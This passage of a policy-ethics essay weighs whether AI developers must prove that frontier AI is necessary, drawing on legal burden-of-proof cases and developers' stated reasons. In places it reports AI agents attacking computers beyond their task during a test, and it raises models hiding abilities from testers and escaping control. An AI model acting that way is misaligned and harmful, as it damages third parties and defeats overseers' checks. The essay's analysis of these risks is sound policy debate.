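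Byskov thinks counting leaves out values such as fairness and overlooks measures that add to people's freedom, such as a subsidy that lets poor families afford a vaccine. He also objects that it gives the choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid the same weight as the freedom to care for one's children. He prefers the capability approach associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be.

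Suppose the director confines two patients to their homes and bars visitors. One sees few people anyway, while the other is disabled and relies on relatives who live elsewhere for daily care. Both have lost the same options, but the order is far harsher for the disabled patient unless the city provides a carer. The director therefore cannot assume that a policy mild for most patients is mild for all.

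Byskov accepts that the number of options still matters, but his approach also needs a theory of which freedoms are valuable. He suggests, for instance, that buying sugary drinks is not a valuable choice in itself, so a ban on them in public institutions might be acceptable. If the party imposing a restriction decides which freedoms are valuable, it can reduce its own burden of proof by calling the freedom trivial, much as the government in *Wilgus* benefited from a narrow definition of its goal. One safeguard is to ask the people affected before settling the policy, which Childress and colleagues recommend in any case.

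### Beyond the reach of a constitution

A charity that runs a city's tuberculosis clinic might give food parcels only to patients who film themselves swallowing every pill. Constitutional rights in the United States mainly restrain the government, so the patients probably could not demand strict scrutiny. The charity would still be intruding on their privacy, which gives it a strong moral reason to consider something milder, such as counting the remaining pills at a weekly visit.

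Childress and colleagues say that private groups often have more freedom than officials because they do not have to justify themselves to the political public. These groups must still respect autonomy, liberty and privacy, and disclose conflicts of interest. Childress and colleagues do not say outright that private groups bear the full burden of moral proof, but this follows fairly naturally from their reasoning, because the burden arises from the infringement, whoever commits it.

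The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* reports that many people think government health measures especially need justification, but it also points out that private organisations deliver vaccines during epidemics and run health campaigns. Governments have powers that charities lack, which may justify asking more of officials, but a private body must still give reasons when it infringes someone's privacy or, like an AI developer, exposes people to danger. If a charity has no good reasons, though, its patients may be able to do little except complain publicly or find another clinic.

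## What AI developers claim when they say advanced AI is needed

A private company that endangers other people owes them reasons for doing so, and the leading AI developers have published many. Few of these are claims that advanced AI is necessary, and most are claims that it would do a lot of good, which can be true even if a safer alternative would do as much.

Suppose a company says that the world needs its next general-purpose model to prevent pandemics. It might mean any of these:

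- The model would help, for example by speeding up vaccine design.
- The model would reduce total risk, because it would remove more danger from pandemics than it adds from AI.
- Nothing safer would do as well. Only this is a necessity claim.

Suppose, using invented figures, that without new AI the chance of a catastrophic pandemic in the next 20 years is 3%. A company's general model would cut that to 1% but add a 1% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, for a total risk of about 2%. A narrow tool that only designs vaccines would cut the pandemic risk to 1.5% and add a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, for a total of about 1.6%. Both reduce total risk, but the narrow tool reduces it more. The company could still say truthfully that only its model gets the *pandemic* risk down to 1%, but that claim leaves out the risk from the model itself.

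Developers give four main reasons for building advanced AI:

| Reason | Goal | Proposed means | Alternative rejected | What the developers claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dangers | Cure diseases and reduce other dangers | Powerful general AI | Not building it | AI would help |
| Safety research | Learn to make future models safe | Building frontier models in-house | Theory, or research on smaller models | Necessity |
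| Less careful rivals | Stop them from leading the field | Careful companies stay at or near the front | Slowing down alone | Lower total risk, and necessity compared with slowing alone |
| Defence | Protect people from attacks that use AI | Capable AI in defenders' hands | Defence without it | AI would help |

### Disease and other existing dangers

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out the benefits of AI in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He repeated the main ones in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" and greatly speed up economic growth. He added that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

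This is a claim that AI would help. Amodei (2026) came a little closer to a comparison that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He explained that he had joined the field because he became convinced that AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. But the most effective way need not be the only adequate one. He was also comparing AI with other ways of doing biology, which leaves open whether the AI has to be general and built quickly.

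The alternative he rejected in September was "not building the technology", which he said would deprive humanity of its benefits. People who want slower development or narrower systems can agree that not building it would do so. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early account of the company's strategy, noted that systems like AlphaFold, a narrow AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, were already speeding up biology. A developer could reply that AlphaFold helps with one step in making a drug and that only general AI can speed up the rest. That reply would be a necessity claim, and it would need evidence about which steps slow research down. Claims that general AI is needed to address pandemics, climate change and other dangers that people hope AI will reduce would need similar evidence.

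If AI development slows, people will die of diseases that a faster programme might have cured. If the goal is to cure most diseases within ten years, a plan that takes twelve fails by definition. The definition of the goal largely settled the eagle-feather case in the same way. Amodei no longer sets the goal that strictly. He now wants to delay critical levels of capability by a year or two, so he must think the extra safety is worth some delay in the cures. He can still say that the world needs AI to cure diseases soon, but not that it needs the fastest possible route.

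### Frontier models for safety research

Anthropic has made an outright necessity claim about safety research. In 2023, it gave as a major reason for its existence the belief that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It considered the alternative of working on smaller models and rejected it for these reasons:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
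- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how methods and problems change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic also argued in a footnote that researchers needed more than ordinary customer access, because they had to develop AI systems in-house to examine a model's inner workings or retrain it. *The Checklist*, a later essay from inside Anthropic, makes the less absolute claim that the company's safety work depends "in large part" on access to frontier technology.

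These are good reasons for some safety researchers to work closely with very capable models. They are weaker reasons for a safety-minded company to build better models than anyone else has, and weaker still for it to sell them. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it at first for safety research, and released it only once the gap with other public models had narrowed. A company can therefore do safety research on a model without releasing it, at least for a while.

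Another alternative is to give outside researchers deep access to other developers' models. Anthropic rejects this in a footnote, but the footnote mentions only ordinary outside access. In September 2026, the company committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. The evaluators will mainly check the company's practices rather than invent safety methods, but the arrangement makes the alternative more plausible than it was in 2023. There are still practical obstacles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies were already giving evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

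The argument also depends on the assumption that somebody will build the dangerous models. The research is meant to make future frontier systems safe, so it would be much less necessary if nobody built them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected and not "the ones we hope for". It set aside the slower path as unlikely and did not argue that this path would be worse.

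It also described circumstances in which it would support a halt. It said that nobody should build very advanced AI if AI safety turned out to be unsolvable. If the problem were nearly that hard, it said, the world might put its efforts into safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". In that scenario, at least, Anthropic thought that useful safety research could continue without more capable models. It added that people should act as if they might be in such a scenario until they had enough evidence that they were not.

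Amodei's more recent comments further weaken the case for ever more capable models. He wrote that slowing down to study the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right on both points, Anthropic was right in 2023 to want more capable models for its research, but safety researchers now have enough to study for some time. Some problems may still appear only in more capable systems, but that would be a reason to build them eventually, after researchers have learned what they can from current models.

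### Less careful rivals

The argument about rivals supports the other three because it explains why a company that fears AI would build it. Developers make this argument about both other companies and other countries.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, shows how the argument can change what a developer promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's 2023 public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, made pausing depend on the company's lead over its competitors.

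According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it stopped to add safeguards and others did not. Less responsible developers could then take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to rivals. Under its old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

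An Anthropic insider who took significant responsibility for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The insider accepted that many people had nonetheless understood the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that this was Anthropic's fault. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

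A careful AI company can be right that slowing down alone would make things worse and still fail to show that racing is necessary. Suppose it has one careless competitor. If both go at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the careful company slows down alone, the careless one leads and the chance rises to 12%. If both slow down, it falls to 4%. Slowing down together is therefore safer than racing, but whether it counts as an alternative depends on whether anyone can bring it about, and a company that keeps racing makes it harder for the other to stop.

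Amodei also argued in his November essay that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could make the total danger from AI lower than it would have been without the company. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When people turn down other companies because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies why, and he reports that the companies soon become more interested in the practice.

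Amodei's baseline here is a world with the same rivals but no Anthropic. Comparing against that world cannot show whether Anthropic needs to be at the front. In the same passage, he admits that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. An obvious alternative is a careful company that stays slightly behind the leader. It would influence its rivals less but also speed up the race less, and Amodei does not estimate either effect.

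The version about countries mainly concerns China. Willison (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States and build more powerful models. Amodei developed the point in September, in a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*. He wrote that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks (roughly, the risks of AI that pursues the wrong goals) that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if these projects avoided those risks, he argued, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

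Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop, finds this incomplete. He asks what it means to lead, since one country might have the best model while another has more robots, factories and energy. He adds that a large American lead might push China to attack before it lost its chance. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey the Chinese government while warning that it may obey nobody. That is not quite fair, because Amodei considered both possibilities. Amodei's description of American companies as carefully preventing alignment risks is harder to defend, because the same essay cited an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers they were never asked to attack, and said that milder incidents had occurred across the industry.

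Developers sometimes describe the arrival of advanced AI as inevitable. In a January essay, Amodei called the coming period "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read that essay as stating flatly that others would go ahead regardless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied to Amodei's September essay that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Amodei and Karpf may be talking about different things, since powerful AI could be bound to arrive eventually even if governments and companies can choose the decade.

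### Defence against attacks that use AI

Developers also say people will need capable AI to protect themselves from other AI. In November, Amodei wrote that AI systems, "pointed in the right direction", were likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that someone has built carelessly or uses maliciously. A hospital might use a capable model to find flaws in its software before an attacker's model does.

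"Among our best tools" is a claim that AI would help, and it implies that there are other good tools. To make it a necessity claim, a developer would have to show that the other tools would be inadequate even with more time to use them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, seems to think that time matters a great deal and that a slower pace is itself a form of defence. After his company's agents broke into other firms' systems, he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had enough time "to harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

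The argument that defenders need advanced AI is strongest when attackers already have capable AI, because a defender whose tools are two years behind the attacker's is at a serious disadvantage, whoever started the race. It is much weaker as a reason to build systems more capable than any attacker has, because attackers may later steal, copy or imitate them. The July incident shows another difficulty, since the attackers were a developer's own agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, rather than criminals or a hostile state.

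### The calls for pacing in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the statement's signatories included senior executives, among them Amodei.

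The signatories of the letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* feared that AI would soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a pace for everyone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the request as one for the ability to brake if necessary, and notes that the signatories disagreed among themselves. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company but expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future".

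In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together. They described coordinated pacing as "likely the only" kind of mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. This argument for slowing down is also a necessity claim, so it too needs evidence that other measures would fail.

Amodei's September essay turned the signatories' request for an option into a proposal to use it. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He gave two reasons, the growing use of AI to build better AI and the July attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

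1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the essay sets out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

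Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, backed the proposal but doubted that research would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. This alternative would not have prevented the July attack, which came from an unreleased model during an internal test.

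### What the developers conceded

Developers who cited rivals as a reason to race used to compare racing with slowing down alone. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly supported a third option, slowing down together. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If he is right, racing at full speed would be the safest available course only if coordination were impossible, and neither he nor Altman claims that it is. The signatories of the July statement had made the narrower claim that the tools for coordination don't exist yet, which is a good reason to start building them.

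The developers gave up less with this concession than it might seem. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would favour established companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply. These are reasons to be suspicious of particular rules and of letting the companies write them, but they do not support the claim that racing is necessary. If anything, a company that can slow down without losing its place has less excuse for refusing.

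The objection to slowing down alone still stands. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators but made no similar promise in September to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei also presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Slowing down alone can never achieve a goal that includes keeping that advantage, however much safer it makes the world. If the goal is only to reduce risk, the company has to explain how much its advantage contributes to safety.

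Amodei holds that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over China. If American companies were eight months ahead, they could spend eight months on safety without being overtaken, so competition with China would be a reason to refuse only a longer delay. But he wants a year or two, which would require a longer lead or an agreement with China. This helps to explain why he asks for both a slowdown and tighter controls on chip exports in the same essay, a combination that The New Indian Express regards as an unresolved tension.

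An agreement might be out of reach. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Compliance would also be hard to check. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the Cold War talks that led to limits on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles but can't distinguish a data centre where an AI is training its successor from one where it is answering everyday questions.

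The obstacle to a joint slowdown could be distrust or a real wish to race. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race that separates these cases. In one, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so reliable inspections could help. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The newspaper places Amodei's essay in the second case, and reports that in the model the laggard stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it runs short of chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing might do more than export controls to make a joint slowdown possible.

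Trade law and free-speech law suggest different ways to treat an alternative that depends on other people's agreement. In the online gambling case, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to count negotiations with Antigua as an alternative because their outcome was uncertain. In *Playboy*, the US Supreme Court did count a publicity campaign as one, although nobody had run it. A slowdown coordinated with China resembles the negotiations. A slowdown among American companies looks more like the campaign, since several of their leaders say they want it and Congress could require it. Amodei called regulation the most effective method of pacing because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

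In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include pacing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had not said whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Under such a pause, no authoritarian state could build AI first, so Amodei would have to rely on the benefits and on his confidence in safety. Neither is a claim of necessity, because the benefits might still come after a long pause, and if people can build AI safely now, they could also build it safely later.

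## Should AI developers bear the burden

Most developers say that advanced AI would help, not that it is necessary, so they have made few necessity claims for anyone to test. The argument for giving them the burden of proof anyway begins with the danger they create for other people:

1. Exposing people to a grave risk without their consent needs a justification.
2. The justification offered for frontier AI is necessity: no safer alternative would adequately reduce dangers such as disease or careless rivals.
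3. Whoever relies on an exception to a rule must establish it.
4. Developers hold most of the evidence.
5. Wrongly accepting the claim may do irreversible harm.
6. Developers should therefore bear the burden of persuasion. If the evidence leaves open whether a safer alternative would work, the necessity claim fails.

### Risking other people's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, defends the premise about consent with a hypothetical taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

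Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model. He notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI and that the stakes are far larger. The driver also asks his passengers first, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks Altman should therefore show more restraint than the driver. The point about stakes is less clear than he suggests, because a successful model may offer much more than five minutes, and even in the driver's case a passenger having a heart attack might tell him to jump.

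Consent is also hard to define here. A patient can refuse an operation, but if each of eight billion people could veto a model, nobody could release one. Häggström accepts this, and adds that such vetoes would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he says this has not happened. Even such an election would leave the outvoted minority, and everyone in other countries, exposed to a risk they had not accepted.

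So the lack of consent cannot by itself forbid the project, or it would forbid most large projects, but it does mean that the developer owes people reasons. Health officials also owe reasons when they quarantine someone who objects, and for Childress and colleagues the burden of moral proof comes from the infringement itself. The constitutional cases add little to this premise, because they protect speech and worship from government restriction, and a developer that endangers people restricts neither.

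### How far the legal cases reach

If only companies that claim necessity have to prove it, a developer can escape the burden by not making the claim. Amodei's case against a pause, for example, relied largely on AI's benefits and on his confidence in its safety. Permit laws avoid this problem by requiring a firm that cannot control a listed chemical's risk to show that no suitable alternative exists, even if the firm would prefer to argue from the chemical's benefits.

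The argument therefore works better if its second premise states what would justify the risk, regardless of what developers say. The premise would then be that a grave risk to people who have not agreed to it is justified only if no safer alternative would do the job adequately. This is a moral claim, which the legal cases illustrate but do not prove. It rests on the same reason that favoured the weight limit over the ban on the cracked bridge. If a safer option would achieve the goal, people bear the extra danger for nothing. Anyone who thinks a large net benefit is always enough will reject the premise, but must then explain why people should accept a 2% chance of disaster when a 0.5% chance would have brought the same benefit.

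The premise that whoever seeks an exception must justify it has plenty of legal support. Governments that restrict speech under strict scrutiny, states that restrict trade and firms that want to fill a wetland must all prove their justification, and each is seeking an exception to an existing legal rule. A company generally does not need a permit to train a frontier model, so it is not seeking an exception to a legal rule. The premise applies to developers only if a legislature creates a permit system, or if one starts from the moral rule against endangering people.

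Justice Brennan's reasoning in *Speiser* is most useful for the premise about irreversible harm. He compared the two possible mistakes and placed the burden of proof on the side with less to lose. A company whose model is wrongly blocked can usually build it later, but if a regulator wrongly permits a model that escapes human control, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. This comparison does not depend on one side being a government, although Bostrom's work on delay shows that it is less one-sided than it first looks.

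### Who holds the information

The best-known defence of the premise about evidence comes from a dispute over nuclear tests. In 1974, the International Court of Justice closed a case that New Zealand had brought against French testing in the Pacific, because France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The Court said New Zealand could return if something later affected the basis of that judgment. When France began a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand returned, fearing that the explosions would crack Mururoa atoll and let radioactive waste leak into the sea.

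Judge Weeramantry dissented when the International Court of Justice (1995) refused to take New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests further. New Zealand had only indirect evidence. It said France had allowed three limited scientific visits to Mururoa and none to Fangataufa, the atoll where the larger explosions had taken place. France replied that the tests were safe and that New Zealand was imagining disasters on a Hollywood scale. Weeramantry wrote that the atoll might withstand a thousand more explosions or might be close to collapse, and that nobody could tell from the available evidence. He observed that the party causing the danger in such cases may hold most of the information needed to prove or disprove it.

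He described two ways to deal with this. The Court could require New Zealand to make out a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer, or it could presume the tests were dangerous unless France proved them safe. He thought international law supported the presumption well enough for the Court to use it, but he instead held New Zealand to a prima facie case and found that it had made one.

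Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply his reasoning to AI. They argue that developers should bear the burden of proof because they ought to understand the threat from their products before selling them. The precautionary principle, in its best-known form, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They admit that using the principle to shift the burden of proof does not yet have sufficient international support. In a footnote, they cite the same Court's 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, in which it said that a precautionary approach does not necessarily reverse the burden of proof.

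International law does not yet put this burden on AI developers. Druzin and colleagues mainly argue that because AI might cause human extinction, states have a duty to regulate it under the precautionary principle and the human right to life. A government could meet that duty by making developers prove their case, but it could also do so in other ways.

The argument from information also supports a weaker conclusion than the numbered argument needs. France knew far more than New Zealand about the rock under Mururoa, just as an AI company knows more than outsiders about how its models behave. But the company has no special knowledge of whether China would accept inspections, or whether biologists with narrow tools could find a vaccine in time. Developers hold most of the evidence on whether their systems are safe, but much less of the evidence on whether the alternatives would fail. They do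 know some things about the alternatives, such as which ones they considered, what a narrower product would have cost and how much of their safety research really needs a new model. That is a good reason to make them disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to rule against them when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Proving safety and proving necessity

Whether a model is safe is a separate question from whether it is necessary. Suppose a company's new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and mostly helps people plan holidays. Few would call it a grave risk, but nobody needs it. Another model might carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and also be the only way to stop a plague that is about to kill a billion people. The case for using that model is strong even though it is dangerous.

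The best-known proposals to put the burden on developers ask for proof of safety. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, made one of the earliest, in a paper written for the AI Safety Summit that the UK held in November 2023. It proposed two limits on the computing power used to train an AI system:

- Above the higher limit, set at roughly the size of ChatGPT in 2023, nobody could train a system except a single international project.
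- Between the two limits, a company could proceed only if it gave regulators positive evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low, which government inspectors would check.
- Below the lower limit, which covers the great majority of AI, nothing would change.

Miotti criticised the responsible scaling policies that Anthropic and others were then adopting because they put the burden of proof on auditors. Under those policies, he argued, a company may keep building larger models until auditors show that one is dangerous. He considered this the opposite of normal practice in high-risk industries such as nuclear power.

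*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed that regulators list the kinds of catastrophe that concern them, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or a loss of human control, and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer would then have to show that it keeps each risk below its limit. It could use evidence about the model's behavior, internal workings and training, and about the company itself, such as whether thieves could steal the model and whether staff could shut it down in an emergency.

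More recently, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This suggests, though less firmly than a vote would, that many people would not give the permission that Häggström's taxi driver asks for.

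None of these proposals requires a developer to show that safer alternatives would fail. That makes sense if the developer can prove safety, because there is then no grave risk to justify. The question of necessity arises when the developer cannot prove safety but wants to go ahead. The EU's chemicals law also addresses safety first and necessity second.

Perhaps no frontier developer can currently prove safety. Miotti conceded that AI experts did not know how to show safety in the way he wanted. Häggström thinks the companies' tests cannot show it, because no finite set of tests covers every situation that may arise after release, and a sufficiently capable model could hide its abilities from the testers. The tests are informative only if the model isn't deceiving anyone, which is part of what they are supposed to establish. He adds that a model can do harm while the company is still testing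 it, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face later confirmed. Proving safety just before public release may therefore be too late.

He also draws a parallel with the first atomic bomb. Physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, concluded that this was very unlikely, and called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that these risks needed further study. If the developer bears the burden, a request for more research counts against release, as it counted against Austria in the lorry case.

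### A company is not a government

Some of the reasons for placing the burden of proof on governments clearly do not apply to companies. Justice Kennedy's worry about official censorship, for example, does not fit an AI developer. Private people and firms also do not normally have to explain why they are doing something the law allows. Making them justify each new product would give officials a great deal of control over what people may invent.

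This is a sound objection to applying strict scrutiny itself to AI companies. But the law already requires some private firms to prove that they have no safer option, such as those that want to fill a wetland or sell a carcinogenic pigment. It does so because of the harm they may cause, even without official power. A large enough danger can justify requiring the same proof from an AI developer, provided that a legislature imposes the requirement.

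In one respect, a company deserves less benefit of the doubt than a government. The Supreme Court deferred to Congress and the executive in *Humanitarian Law Project* partly because of their public responsibilities. Voters can remove officials who misuse that trust, but not the head of an AI company, whose shareholders may also profit from the risk.

### Critics should have to show the danger first

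Opponents of AI regulation often say that the danger is imaginary. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, which complained that a California safety bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a related doubt from the writer Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence we cannot yet conceive of. The paper replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People once found viruses hard to imagine, and biological warfare is now a real danger.

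That reply shows only that the danger could be real. If possibility were enough to shift the burden, anyone could stop any project by describing a disaster that its developers could not disprove. California lost *Brown* partly because it could not show that violent games harmed children, and a critic who wants to stop an AI project should also have to offer some evidence.

Weeramantry's approach gives a better answer. He wrote, about radioactive waste at sea, that once a danger is "within the bounds of reasonable possibility", the burden shifts to those who say the activity is safe. Critics of AI can meet that standard largely with the developers' own statements. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear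 war. These are opinions rather than measurements, and Druzin and colleagues point out that most experts who give such warnings call the probability unclear rather than high. But they come from the people who know the technology best and have commercial reasons to say the opposite, which is enough to require an answer from the developers.

It is reasonable to give critics a burden of production, which requires them to offer credible evidence of danger and name a safer alternative, and to require the developer to answer both. Critics should not also have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. In the climate negotiations of 1991, a diplomat speaking for small island states rejected a demand for conclusive proof of global warming: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Proof that an AI system is dangerous could also come too late to prevent the harm.

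### Nobody can prove that nothing else would work

A company could study alternatives for decades without showing that none of them would work, so a rule that requires this proof before the company may proceed amounts to a ban. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who makes a broader complaint about the precautionary principle. He calls it paralysing because every option carries some risk, so the principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

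Some proposals deserve this criticism. Druzin and colleagues say that governments should not authorise AI products until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. Nobody fully understands the effects of the models already in use, or of cars and antidepressants, so a regulator who applied this standard literally would not approve any AI product.

The objection is much weaker if the developer has to answer only the alternatives that critics propose, as the government did in *Wilgus*, the eagle-feather case. Suppose critics propose that a company study its present models for a year before training the next one, and build a separate tool for vaccine design in the meantime. The company could reply that the tool cannot predict side effects, which cause most vaccine candidates to fail, or that its researchers have run out of useful experiments on the present models. Outsiders can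 check such specific claims. The law of alternatives also doesn't usually demand certainty. Even the EU's Court of Justice, which is strict about chemicals, tolerates negligible uncertainties.

If evidence that safer alternatives would fail is still missing, a developer who bears the burden of proof loses. The result is a temporary ban on the systems in question, and it is more honest to call it one. Miotti openly wanted such a ban for the largest systems, while leaving most AI alone. Whether the ban is a defect of this rule depends on what people lose while they wait.

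### Waiting also costs lives

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of that loss. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases of old age that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so fairly soon. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

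His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

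(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This seriously challenges the premise about irreversible harm, because the death of a person waiting for a cure is also irreversible. If wrongly refusing the technology deprives existing people of most of the life they could have had, Brennan's comparison of mistakes might support going ahead.

The 97% figure is much less useful to a developer than it looks, because it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. More importantly, the formula compares building superintelligence with never building it, but a claim of necessity also has to hold up against building it later or more safely. A patient who would die without surgery may still be better off waiting a month for a better surgeon.

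Bostrom's later models include that option, and their results are more moderate. He assumes that the risk falls as safety research progresses, and asks how long it is worth waiting. If the initial risk is low, launching at once is usually best. If it is higher, a delay is often worthwhile, though typically for less than ten years. Waiting helps little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

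He also expects research to speed up once systems capable of superintelligence exist, because researchers can then study those systems directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This supports a short pause at the end and counts against critics who would slow the earlier stages, since they would have to explain why safety research on today's models justifies the delay.

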